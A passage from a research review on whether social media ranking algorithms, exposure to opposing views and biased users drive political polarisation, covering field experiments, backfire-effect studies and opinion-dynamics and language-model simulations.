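In the Challenge, people seem to have warmed to the other party about as much as they cooled towards their own. On the scales that combine the thermometer with the questions about friends, feelings towards the other party improved by 0.025 standard deviations and feelings towards people's own party worsened by 0.028. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, and the 1.5-degree figure also misses the usual 5 per cent threshold. If about half of the 1.5 degrees came from greater warmth towards opponents, the figure to compare with 2.1 degrees is about 0.7.

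There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect in the Challenge. Piccardi and colleagues selected people whose feeds were at least 5 per cent political and asked them to use X daily on a computer, which they did for an average of 44 minutes and a median of 19. Challenge participants averaged about 10 minutes a day on a computer across all three sites, and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones. They also answered surveys weeks or months after the rankings changed, when any novelty may have worn off.

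The Challenge team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking for everybody. The ranking would also apply on phones, users who became less polarised would share less polarising material, and politicians and journalists would have a reason to write differently. This is plausible but untested. Writers would also have a reason to learn which wording ranks well, and might make the same attacks in compassionate language.

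*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* contrasts randomised experiments, which often find small or null effects, with studies of naturally occurring changes, which more consistently link social media to polarisation, hate crimes and lower trust. Effects that spread between users, which most experiments miss, could explain the difference. But the effects of naturally occurring changes are harder to separate from those of other events at the time.

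### Turning degrees into years

Both teams compare their effects with the long rise in affective polarisation in the United States. Piccardi and colleagues equate their two effects with about 3 and 3.6 years of the national trend. Stray and colleagues say that theirs corresponds to reversing about two and a half years. The method is to divide the effect by the average annual change:

Years = effect of the experiment ÷ average change per year

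The answer depends heavily on the units. The table applies the formula to several versions of the results. The figures in standard deviations use the Integrity Institute's estimate that affective polarisation grew by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or 0.0275 a year.

| Result | Effect | Trend per year | "Years" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less hostility on X, warmth towards the other party | 2.11° | about 0.7° | 3 |
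| More hostility on X, warmth towards the other party | 2.48° | about 0.7° | 3.6 |
| Challenge, gap between the parties in degrees | 1.48° | 0.6° | 2.5 |
| Challenge, the same gap in standard deviations | 0.042 | 0.0275 | 1.5 |
| Challenge, full index in standard deviations | 0.027 | 0.0275 | 1 |

The same experiment can therefore be described as reversing either one year of polarisation or two and a half. These figures also leave out the uncertainty. With an annual trend of 0.7 degrees, the interval for less hostility on X runs from about 0.2 to 5.8 years. For the Challenge, the interval in degrees converts to a range from about 5 years of improvement to a very slight worsening.

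The bigger problem is that converting effects into years of national polarisation makes small effects look large, because the trend is slow. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which one-off exercises to reduce polarisation, such as watching a video or talking to somebody from the other side, shifted thermometer ratings by an average of 5.4 degrees. By the same arithmetic, one short exercise would undo nine years of national polarisation, which is implausible. The effects of such exercises also tend to wear off.

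The effect of a change in ranking could last for as long as the platform kept the change, as Stray and colleagues argue, but it would not necessarily grow. If a week with less hostility in the feed has an effect equal in size to three years of the national trend, ten weeks would not necessarily equal thirty years. Converting the effect into years also does not show what caused the trend, just as aspirin lowering a fever does not show that a lack of aspirin caused it.

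After a week with hardly any hostile posts, someone who had rated the other party at 30 degrees would on average rate it at about 32. That change is small, but it would matter more if it applied to millions of people and lasted.

### What hostility does that like-mindedness does not

Cutting like-minded posts on Facebook by a third for three months did not detectably change how people felt about the other party, but moving hostile posts down on X did within a week. Low statistical power does not explain the difference, because the Facebook study could have detected an effect smaller than the 0.027 standard deviations found in the Challenge.

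A likely explanation is that the Facebook experiment left most of the hostility in place. Posts from like-minded sources are usually harmless, so removing 51 a day may remove very few attacks on the other party. Uncivil posts fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of the feed. On X, the extension removed nearly 10 per cent of the posts people saw, all chosen for their hostility.

The result for the chronological feed is harder to explain. It cut uncivil posts on Facebook by almost half. If hostility is what matters, that should have reduced affective polarisation, which did not detectably change. However, uncivil posts fell by only about 1.4 percentage points as a share of the feed, and the increase in political and untrustworthy posts may have offset this. Incivility is also different from partisan hostility. Swearing about a football referee is uncivil but unrelated to the parties, and a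 post can express partisan hostility by politely arguing for jailing the opposition.

Add News neither demoted nor removed hostile posts, yet it had about the same effect as the ranking that demoted toxic posts, so reducing hostility is probably not the only way to make a feed less polarising. Ranking on X sharply reduces the share of posts from news outlets, and Add News may have worked by restoring some of that news.

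The studies of hostility and like-mindedness also differ in their participants, platforms and years. The participants on X had much more political feeds than Facebook users, and may react more strongly to any change in political content. A better experiment would randomly assign users of one platform to see fewer like-minded posts, fewer hostile posts, fewer of both, or an unchanged feed. If hostility matters rather than like-mindedness, both groups that see fewer hostile posts should feel warmer towards their opponents, and the group that sees fewer like-minded posts alone should not.

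Until somebody runs that experiment, the results weaken the filter bubble argument and give some support to the provocation argument. They suggest that just mixing in more sources from the other side will do little to reduce polarisation, but they do not show that one-sided feeds are harmless over many years.

The evidence for provocation is incomplete because Piccardi and colleagues tested how hostile posts affect readers, not whether ranking by engagement shows people more of them. Milli and colleagues found that ranking did so on Twitter in 2023, raising the share of posts hostile to the author's opponents by about a third. This increase is larger than the 23 per cent increase that made people colder in the experiment on X, although the two teams defined hostility differently.

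In the data that Piccardi and colleagues collected, political posts drew more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking may therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts, a third of which were hostile in these feeds. If so, reducing the weight on angry replies might help less than its supporters hope, and a platform would have to consider the content of posts as well as people's reactions to them.

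## Whether meeting opposing views moderates people or hardens them

Platforms could respond to complaints about one-sided feeds by adding posts from the other side. The effect on polarisation would depend on its cause. If ranking hides opposing views from people who would otherwise learn from them, as Eli Pariser feared, showing those views should bring people closer together. If people reason towards the conclusions they want, we would expect them to ignore the new posts, or to argue against them and become surer of their own views. If the provocation argument is right, the result would depend on which opponents people meet.

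### The backfire effect

Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, reported the best-known evidence that unwelcome facts can strengthen a belief. In autumn 2005 they gave 130 students at an American university a mock news story in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. For some students, the story added that an official report had found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion. Among conservatives who read this correction, 64 per cent believed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not read it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect and suggested that people who argue hard against an unwelcome claim can end up with more reasons for their old belief than they started with.

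Only 33 of the students were conservatives, so the difference amounts to about five people. When Nyhan and Reifler ran a simpler version of the experiment the following spring, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons. They could not say why. Possible reasons are that the Bush administration had been relying less on the weapons to justify the war, that conservatives had come to care less about the subject, and that the new question was less ambiguous. The story's source, either the *New York Times* or Fox News, also made no detectable difference in the second experiment, although many conservatives distrust the *Times* and like Fox.

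Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for the backfire effect on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose divisive subjects where it should have appeared, but no correction produced it. Though they found no backfire, they said in an interview with the journalism institute Poynter (2016) about an earlier draft that people were especially glad to accept a correction when it contradicted the other side.

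Guess and Coppock looked for hardening in response to arguments and evidence, rather than corrections, in experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. They estimated the effects of information for and against each policy, separately for people with different starting opinions. Of the 24 estimates, 23 were in the direction of the information, and 11 of the 24 were statistically significant. The gun control experiment is the least informative, because it took place in the weeks after a mass shooting in Orlando and the information hardly changed anyone's opinion.

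People can move towards the evidence on average even if a minority backfire and move away from it. If nine people move one point towards the evidence and a tenth moves three points away, the average still moves 0.6 points towards it. Guess and Coppock acknowledge this and conclude only that backfire is the exception. Their finding is still a serious problem for the strongest version of the cognitive bias explanation, which holds that contact with opposing evidence itself drives people apart.

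### Same information, same direction

In *Persuasion in Parallel*, the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021) builds on these results. He argues from a large set of survey experiments that when people from opposing groups receive the same information, their views generally move in the same direction by similar amounts. The movement is usually small, about 5 percentage points or 0.1 standard deviations. In surveys over several decades, opinion in different parts of American society has similarly tended to rise and fall together on most issues.

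When two groups move in the same direction by the same amount, the distance between them does not shrink. In the invented example below, voters place themselves on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right), and each argument moves every reader half a point towards the side it favours.

| What people read | Left voters | Right voters | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Everybody reads the same right-wing argument | 3.5 | 7.5 | 4 |
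| Everybody reads one argument from each side | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Each group reads its own side's argument | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Each group reads the other side's argument | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3 |

A balanced feed would therefore leave existing disagreements unchanged, while a one-sided feed would widen them, even though nobody in the example is biased in judging what they read. Coppock's finding counts against the idea that biased judgement pushes people apart, but it makes the selection of material more important, whether by an algorithm, a friend or the reader. Coppock suspects that existing differences of opinion come mainly from unequal exposure to arguments and from signals about which groups support which positions.

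"Similar amounts" is a loose description. In Coppock's opening example, 860 people recruited online either read or did not read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Republicans' support was already more than a point higher, so the article widened the gap by about 0.6 points, polarising opinion on the issue without any backfire. The difference between the two effects is more than twice its standard error, and the gap was still wider by about the same amount ten days later.

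Coppock thinks such differences rarely matter politically, and the group that already agrees with an argument is not always the one that moves more. In the death penalty experiment, each study suggesting that executions fail to deter crime lowered support by 0.33 points among the penalty's supporters and by 0.04 among its opponents, which brought the groups closer. Supporters started near the top of the scale, so they had more room to move down than up. The experiments rule out a general tendency for the two sides to move in opposite directions, but they do not show that every argument leaves the gap unchanged.

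Coppock's claim covers facts and arguments, but not messages about which groups support a policy. When survey respondents learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republicans usually become more favourable to it and Democrats less favourable. Social media posts often combine the two kinds of message, since readers can see who is making the argument.

### Weeks of contact with the other side

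Three experiments changed what people saw in their ordinary lives for weeks, instead of showing them a message in a survey.

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that began in October 2017 with a survey of 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the posts.

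Republicans who received the offer finished 0.12 points (about 0.11 standard deviations) more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy opinions than Republicans who did not. Democrats finished 0.02 points more liberal, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bail and colleagues had predicted that any backfire would be stronger among conservatives, which makes the Republican result harder to dismiss as a fluke.

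They also give a much larger estimate, 0.60 points, for the 53 Republicans who answered all the questions about the posts correctly. The method takes the average effect on everyone who received the offer and attributes all of it to the people who complied. Only about one in six Republicans met the strictest definition of compliance, so the estimate becomes about five times as large whether or not attention mattered, and it does not show that closer attention caused a stronger backlash.

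Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, used a gentler method with far more people. In February and March 2018, 37,494 American Facebook users completed a survey, and some received an offer at the end to follow up to four liberal or four conservative news outlets, such as MSNBC or Fox News. About half of those who received an offer followed at least one outlet, without being paid to do so. About two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey.

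People were willing to read the other side's news when it appeared in front of them. Among those whose browsing Levy could observe, offering opposing outlets raised visits to those outlets' websites by 79 per cent in the first two weeks, from 1.7 to about 3. Being offered liberal rather than conservative outlets shifted the average slant of the news sites people visited by 14 per cent of the usual gap between liberals and conservatives, so the new visits did not simply replace others of a similar slant.

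Their political opinions did not detectably change in either direction. The estimate was 0.005 standard deviations, and Levy could rule out an effect larger than 0.8 per cent of the gap between liberals and conservatives. But people offered opposing outlets became slightly less hostile to the other party than people offered like-minded ones. The difference in affective polarisation was 0.03 standard deviations among everyone who received an offer and 0.06 among those who accepted. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 0.58 and 0.96 degrees respectively, though these changes, taken alone, were not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

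The comparison with like-minded outlets doesn't show whether opposing news made people less hostile or like-minded news made them more so. Levy's comparisons with people who got no offer suggest that opposing news reduced hostility. However, the people who got no offer were more likely to complete the final survey, and after allowing for this Levy could not rule out that opposing news had no effect.

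Facebook's algorithm also limited how much people saw of the opposing outlets they had agreed to follow. In the first two weeks, people offered like-minded outlets saw 64 extra posts from them, while those offered opposing outlets saw only 31. Some of the difference arose because people accepted fewer opposing outlets and then used Facebook slightly less, but the largest part arose because the algorithm showed fewer posts from the opposing outlets they did follow. Levy points out that the algorithm may have been responding to users' past behaviour rather than to politics as such.

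The third experiment used television. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla explain that they used data from internet-connected televisions to find regular Fox News viewers, then paid a random group of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for four weeks in September 2020. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the 763 participants were overwhelmingly strong conservatives who had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week. About 40 per cent of the participants were in the paid group, which watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and had to pass quizzes about the programmes to get the money.

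People who watched CNN accepted some of what they heard. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they became 7 percentage points more likely to support voting by mail and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They rated Donald Trump about 3 degrees lower on a feeling thermometer, but their votes and party loyalties did not change, and their attitudes to policing, climate change and race stayed much the same. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of the version that Broockman and Kalla published in 2025, reports that people learned about the subjects CNN had covered and moderated their views on them.

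Broockman and Kalla think much of the change came from facts that Fox had left out. Fox said little about how American infection rates compared with those in other countries during the pandemic, while CNN said little about Trump's part in agreements between Israel and two Arab states. This supports Pariser's worry about missing information, although here a television channel, rather than an algorithm, chose what to leave out. The experiment cannot separate the effect of watching CNN from that of watching less Fox, and it did not test whether regular CNN viewers would respond to Fox the same way.

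Lempinen reports that two months later most participants had returned to Fox and to their earlier opinions. Kalla was more cautious, telling Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive but that many of the effects seemed to have faded.

| | Twitter, 2017 | Facebook, 2018 | Television, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of opposing views | Politicians, commentators, media and campaign groups | News outlets | CNN |
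| Opinions | Republicans moved away from the other side; no clear change among Democrats | No detectable change | Moved towards the other side on some issues |
| Feelings | Not a main outcome | Slightly less hostility to the other party | Cooler towards Trump and Republican politicians, no more trust in Biden |

### Why only the Twitter experiment backfired

Levy suggests that payment explains why the Facebook and Twitter experiments had different results. A conservative who found MSNBC infuriating could ignore it on Facebook, but was paid to keep following a liberal account on Twitter. The people whose views were most likely to harden would therefore show up in the Twitter results but not in the Facebook ones.

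The CNN experiment is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Broockman and Kalla also paid conservatives and tested them on what they had seen, yet their opinions moved towards CNN's. However, these participants had said beforehand that they were willing to watch CNN, whereas the Twitter users did not know what they were agreeing to follow.

The source of the messages may matter more than the payment. Politicians and campaigners signal which side supports what, and under Coppock's exception such signals can push the two parties in opposite directions. News reports carry fewer of these signals and more information. Six hours of television a week can also convey more unfamiliar facts than two dozen short posts a day. Bail and colleagues suggest that people may also have resented hearing from political elites, who are more polarised than ordinary voters.

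Their design cannot confirm any of this. The control group did not follow an account from its own side, so Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind. The liberal account also reposted more messages from women and ethnic minorities, which could have affected Republicans separately from the arguments. The experiment also did not include independents or occasional Twitter users. Levy's much larger sample showed no sign of backfire among liberals or conservatives, so backfire is best treated as a real possibility under conditions that nobody has yet identified.

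If the effect of opposing views depends on their source, ordinary feeds may provide the wrong kind of contact. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking increased the share of opponents whom users placed at the far end of the other side. Posts from these people are more like the reposts in the Twitter experiment than like a newspaper subscription. A platform that added opposing posts regardless of who wrote them might achieve nothing. When Facebook raised the share of posts from opposing sources in 2020, attitudes did not detectably change. Choosing the posts more carefully may not be enough either. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, two rankings replaced political posts, and neither significantly reduced affective polarisation.

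### Learning from people one dislikes

Someone who favours the motivated reasoning explanation can accept nearly all the evidence against the backfire effect and still object that it concerns the wrong outcome. Most of the survey experiments measured beliefs about facts or support for policies, not affective polarisation (dislike of the other political side).

Coppock argues that proponents of backlash theories confuse people's dislike of a message with its effect on their opinions. Readers may find an argument irritating and still move slightly towards it. This is a good defence of parallel persuasion, but affective polarisation could still increase if readers become irritated with the people making the argument.

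In the CNN experiment, viewers accepted some of what they heard and became more aware of bias on Fox, but they did not think better of CNN or trust Biden more. If the gap between their feelings about the two sides narrowed, it was because they thought less of their own. In Levy's experiment, by contrast, people became less hostile to the other party without adopting its opinions.

Levy suggests that people learned why opponents hold their views but didn't find the reasons persuasive. This fits with the largest effect, which was on a question about how hard people found it to see things from each party's point of view. Levy found no strong effect on knowledge of current events, and no sign that people saw the other party as less extreme than before. If this explanation is right, a feed could reduce dislike of opponents without reducing disagreement about policy.

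Survey experiments also differ from feeds in how people encounter a message. Participants who agree to read a 1,000-word article mostly read it, while someone on a phone can scroll past it in a second, or see it only because a friend shared it to mock it. The effect of a single message also fades, and Coppock finds that between a third and a half of it remains after ten days. A feed can repeat the message every day, but an experiment with one article cannot show whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. The Fox viewers' return to their old opinions suggests that even the effects of a month of heavy exposure may fade unless the exposure continues.

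Chatbots could make contact with opposing arguments much easier, because they can answer a reader's particular objections. Leung and Urminsky tested chatbot answers in 2025 and found that they changed beliefs, but mostly on non-partisan topics, and the study did not measure feelings about political opponents. If persuasion moves both parties in the same direction by about the same amount, a chatbot that gives everybody the same answer will not bring them closer together, and one that follows the slant of each user's question will move them further apart.

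## Whether biased users and ranking algorithms need each other

Many studies of polarisation try to separate the algorithm's influence from the user's, but some researchers think the two work together too closely for this to be the right approach. He and Fan (2025), in *Emotion as a cross-layer mechanism in filter bubbles*, describe three filters. People prefer information that confirms their beliefs, like-minded friends and groups reinforce that preference, and algorithms learn it from people's behaviour and amplify it. Friends may matter more in private messaging groups, and algorithms more in personalised feeds. Emotion affects all three filters, because an angry person may use hostile search terms, side with their group and click on posts that lead the algorithm to show them more like those.

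The psychologist Jay Van Bavel takes a similar position. According to the Sustainable Media Center's *The Funhouse Mirror* (2026), an interviewer asked him whether platforms give audiences what they crave or manufacture conflict, and summed up his answer as "both". He argues that people evolved to rally round their group and that platforms exploit this. Facebook, for instance, once gave an angry reaction five times the weight of a like. Van Bavel posts the same studies on X and LinkedIn but almost never gets abuse on LinkedIn. That fits his argument, but ranking is only one possible reason. LinkedIn users also know that their employer can easily find what they write.

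This view is hard to disagree with and hard to test. He and Fan acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from one-off observations and platform records, which rarely establish causes. *Consensus or conflict?* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of recommender systems for evidence of the feedback loop between users and their recommendations. Only 14 showed it directly, and some of those were computer models whose designers had built the loop in.

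Biased users and ranking algorithms might cause polarisation only in combination, or either might be enough alone. In the first case, fixing either would prevent polarisation. In the second, fixing only one might achieve very little. Mathematical models can't show which is true of real people, but they can show what each cause could do alone.

### Biased users without an algorithm

*Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2013) starts from a model by Morris DeGroot. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1, the two extremes. At each step, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions.

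Dandekar and colleagues prove that this averaging never increases disagreement between connected people, however strongly people prefer others like themselves (homophily). An extreme friend may pull a moderate person outwards, but the moderate person also pulls the friend inwards. Homophily can therefore keep two groups apart for a long time, but it cannot drive them further apart. Averaging also cannot explain why like-minded groups become more extreme after a discussion, because it cannot move anyone beyond the range of opinions the group started with.

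To explain growing disagreement, the researchers add biased assimilation, so that people find agreeable opinions more convincing:

New opinion = (w·x + xᵇ·s) ÷ (w + xᵇ·s + (1 − x)ᵇ·(d − s))

- x is the person's current opinion, and w is the weight they give it
- d is the total weight they give their neighbours
- s is the sum of the neighbours' opinions, each multiplied by its weight, so s ÷ d is the neighbours' average opinion
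- b is the strength of the bias, from 0 upwards

When b is 0, the rule is ordinary averaging. When b is higher, people who lean towards 1 give more weight to their neighbours' support for 1 and less to their support for 0.

Suppose Nadia's opinion is 0.6. She gives it a weight of 1 and gives her neighbours a total weight of 2. The neighbours' opinions average 0.5, which is neutral, so s is 1. Without bias, her new opinion is (0.6 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.53, which is more moderate than before. If b is 2, xᵇ is 0.36 and (1 − x)ᵇ is 0.16, so her new opinion is (0.6 + 0.36) ÷ (1 + 0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.63, which is more extreme than before.

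Dandekar and colleagues prove that if the bias parameter b is above 1 and a person's surroundings stay evenly balanced, an opinion that starts above 0.5 eventually reaches 1, and one that starts below 0.5 eventually reaches 0. Bias that strong can therefore polarise people without an algorithm.

If the model describes real people at all, most of them probably have a bias (b) below 1. The researchers designed the rule to reproduce the 1979 death penalty experiment, whose polarisation result has not held up. The rule also implies a backfire effect among committed people. Somebody with an opinion of 0.9 and a bias of 2, whose neighbours average 0.25, would move to 0.92, and experiments have rarely found such reactions.

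### When bias needs company

With weaker bias, the outcome depends on the network. Dandekar and colleagues analyse two groups of equal size, one starting above 0.5 and the other equally far below it. Members have h times as many ties within their group as with the other group. To simplify the analysis, a member's previous opinion has no influence except through bias. The groups converge on 0.5 if the bias, b, is less than 2 ÷ (h + 1). If b is between that value and 1, they settle at different opinions and never converge. If b is 1 or more, they move to opposite extremes.

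The table applies this result to groups that start at 0.7 and 0.3 and have a bias of 0.5.

| Ties within the group for each tie across | Final opinions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 and 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.87 and 0.13 |
| 9 | 0.98 and 0.02 |

Without bias, the groups would agree in all three cases. With this amount of bias, they still agree if the network is mixed enough, but move apart if it is not. Here polarisation requires both bias and segregation, so software that made the network more segregated could turn agreement into polarisation.

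*Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion using a simulated network that changes over time. People in the network prefer to connect with others who express similar opinions, and the platform suggests friends of friends. High polarisation came from the combination.

Bias does not always have this effect, even in theory. Dandekar and colleagues also model "surprising validators", people who are similar to the listener in some way but bring unwelcome news. If bias affects only whom people listen to, and they then take in whatever that person thinks, disagreement cannot grow, however strong the bias. The Challenging Stereotypes ranking in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a similar idea but had no significant effect on polarisation.

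### Why the algorithm may have no fixed share

Now suppose an algorithm fills Nadia's feed with posts that average 0.75 instead of 0.5, while her starting opinion and the weights stay the same.

| Nadia's opinion after one step | Sources average 0.5 | Sources average 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No bias (b = 0) | 0.533 | 0.700 |
| Bias (b = 2) | 0.632 | 0.704 |

Compared with the top left figure, bias alone adds 0.098 and the slanted feed alone adds 0.167. Together they add only 0.170, less than the sum of 0.265, because when nearly everything in the feed already favours Nadia's side, she sees little that her bias would lead her to reject.

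The algorithm's share of the 0.170 depends on whether Nadia is still biased when the platform balances the feed. If she is, her opinion falls from 0.704 to 0.632, which removes 42 per cent of the total. If she loses her bias first, her opinion hardly changes, and balancing the feed then removes the remaining 98 per cent. A platform can change its ranking more easily than its users' psychology, so the 42 per cent figure is more useful for deciding whether to balance the feed.

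The answer also changes with time. The next table shows where Nadia ends up if her sources never change.

| Nadia's final opinion | Sources average 0.5 | Sources average 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No bias (b = 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Moderate bias (b = 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Strong bias (b = 2) | 1 | 1 |

With moderate bias, the bias and the feed amplify each other. Bias alone adds nothing, the feed alone adds 0.25, and together they add 0.40. With strong bias, the feed doesn't change the user's final position, but she reaches it sooner. The same model can therefore support the claim that algorithms amplify bias and the claim that they are irrelevant, depending on how biased people are and how long they spend on the platform.

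### An algorithm without biased users

In the first of these tables, Nadia moved from 0.6 to 0.70 without any bias. The proof that averaging cannot polarise doesn't apply here, because it covers people who influence each other. Nadia's friends would move towards her, while a feed that draws on a huge supply of posts can stay more extreme than its reader. If an equally unbiased person at 0.4 gets a feed averaging 0.25, that person moves to 0.30, and the gap between them and Nadia doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

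Whether software produces such feeds depends on its design. Dandekar and colleagues analyse three simple recommenders that suggest red or blue books based on what readers with overlapping tastes own. One always suggests the book with the highest relevance score. If 60 per cent of a reader's books are red and the catalogue is very large, that book will be red every time. This recommender polarises even readers who are equally willing to accept either colour.

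The other two recommenders pick a random book from the reader's shelf and suggest one like it, so blue books keep appearing. Suppose they suggest red 55 per cent of the time. An unbiased reader's new books will be 55 per cent red, which brings the shelf slightly closer to balance. If a biased reader gets the same suggestions but accepts red ones with a probability of 0.6 and blue ones with a probability of 0.4, the new books will be 65 per cent red, which makes the shelf more extreme.

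Large platforms also sort posts by score, which makes them more like the first recommender. But the comparison is only approximate, because they show many posts at a time and predict engagement instead of agreement.

Belkin and Madsen (*Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, 2025) simulated users who update their beliefs rationally, by Bayes' rule. Personalised recommendations still increased issue polarisation by a small but statistically significant amount. Statistical significance means less in a simulation than in an experiment on people, because researchers can make almost any difference significant by running the simulation more times. When Belkin and Madsen gave users a preference for novelty, polarisation did not fall significantly.

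Rational users can polarise in this way because they reason only from what they see. Suppose two people each think a policy has a 50 per cent chance of working, and each reads three articles about it. Both assume an article is twice as likely to reach a conclusion if it is true as if it is false. One person gets two articles in favour and one against, and now puts the chance that the policy works at 67 per cent. The other gets the reverse and puts it at 33 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, unless they know how the software chose the articles and fail to allow for it.

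### Friend suggestions

Software can also segregate a network without using any information about people's opinions. *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (Santos, Lelkes and Levin, 2021) models features such as "People you may know", which tend to suggest people who share many contacts with the user. These people usually belong to the user's circle already, so the suggestions add ties within circles and few between them. In the model, the resulting networks were prone to polarisation even though nobody was trying to avoid disagreement.

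Santos and colleagues also simulated populations in which some people move closer to the views of opponents they meet and others become more opposed to them. Connecting people who shared few contacts made opinions more moderate overall. Santos has since worked on recommendations that consider both opinions and shared contacts, described in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026).

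The method of suggesting contacts also matters in other recent models. In *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026), simulated people who could connect with anyone who shared their opinion tended to split into two camps. When they connected through friends of friends instead, final polarisation was higher and the network broke into many small fragments.

Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, compared suggestions based on shared contacts with recommendations of posts close to the user's own opinion. In a network of 500 simulated users, the opinion-based recommendations divided the network first and polarised opinions later, but more strongly. With suggestions based on shared contacts, opinions usually polarised before the network divided. If a real platform's network also divided before opinions polarised, an experiment lasting a few weeks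 might find changes in whom people follow but miss the later polarisation.

However, Zhao and colleagues cannot show what recommendation would do to unbiased users, because all the users in their model ignore posts more than 0.45 away from their own opinion on a scale from −1 to 1. The users also sometimes unfollow people who disagree with them and follow people who agree instead.

*Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi et al., 2026) replaced such rules with language models, which simulated users who read each post and then stated a new opinion. The recommendations either added ties to the network or showed each post to some additional strangers. Average polarisation and extremity were higher with recommendations than without, by up to 0.12 on scales with a maximum of 1. The recommendations also gave users more posts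 to react to, so some of the increase may have come from extra contact rather than from the choice of whom to connect.

### A platform of simulated partisans

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, used language models to test how many of social media's problems would remain on a very simple platform. They created 500 simulated users with profiles based on an American voter survey, including each person's party, religion and interests. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow somebody.

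The users soon formed partisan clusters, with about 92 per cent of ties falling within a group on average. This corresponds to −0.84 on the index Larooij and Törnberg used, where −1 means that all ties are within groups and 0 means that ties within and between groups are equally common. A tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users attracted slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of about 0.1.

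The researchers then tried six changes, in more extreme forms than a commercial platform would probably accept.

| Change | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Choose posts from strangers by date instead of popularity | Attention spread much more evenly | Clusters remained, and extreme users gained relative influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly | No measurable change in clusters or extreme users' influence |
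| Favour posts from the other party | Very little | Users still engaged mainly with their own side |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | More ties between parties, and less advantage for extreme users | Attention became more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Very little | Clusters and extreme users' influence remained |
| Hide users' biographies | Very little | Clusters and extreme users' influence remained |

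Favouring empathy and reasoning reduced partisan division most, but it moved the index only from −0.84 to −0.74, so about 87 per cent of ties were still within a group. Larooij and Törnberg blame the way reposting builds the network. People repost what provokes them, and their followers discover new accounts through those reposts, so the accounts that provoke reactions gain more followers.

They conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. The main version of the simulation does not quite show this, because half of every timeline consisted of popular posts from accounts the user did not follow, which is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. The version that chose strangers' posts by date is a better test. The clusters still appeared in that version, so they did not depend on ranking.

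The simulation also doesn't show that clusters form without biased users. A language model that plays a committed Republican and reads other users' biographies will probably favour Republicans, as real Twitter users favoured their own party in the follow-back experiments. So the simulation supports the claim that partisan users can segregate themselves without a ranking algorithm. It doesn't provide direct evidence about issue or affective polarisation, because the researchers measured who followed and reposted whom, not whether opinions or feelings changed.

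A separate model by Törnberg, presented in the draft *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025), comes closer to removing both causes. It follows Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which neighbourhoods can divide sharply even though nobody wants to live only among people like themselves. In Törnberg's version, when one dissenter leaves an online community, the remaining dissenters fit in less well and become more likely to leave too. Törnberg found some support for this on Reddit's men's rights forum, where users whose language was further from the forum's norm were more likely to quit. The model doesn't require users to want everyone to agree, but it does require them to dislike being badly out of place. The result is also an echo chamber, which may or may not make its members more extreme.

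### What the models assume

Models can differ even on whether recommendation increases polarisation. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* assumes that people with very different opinions do not influence each other, and finds that an algorithm favouring like-minded contact splits people into more opinion groups. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* adds news media to a similar model. In that model, a recommender can help open-minded people settle on a shared view if the media are balanced, and can protect a moderate group if the media are extremist, by limiting people's contact with those media.

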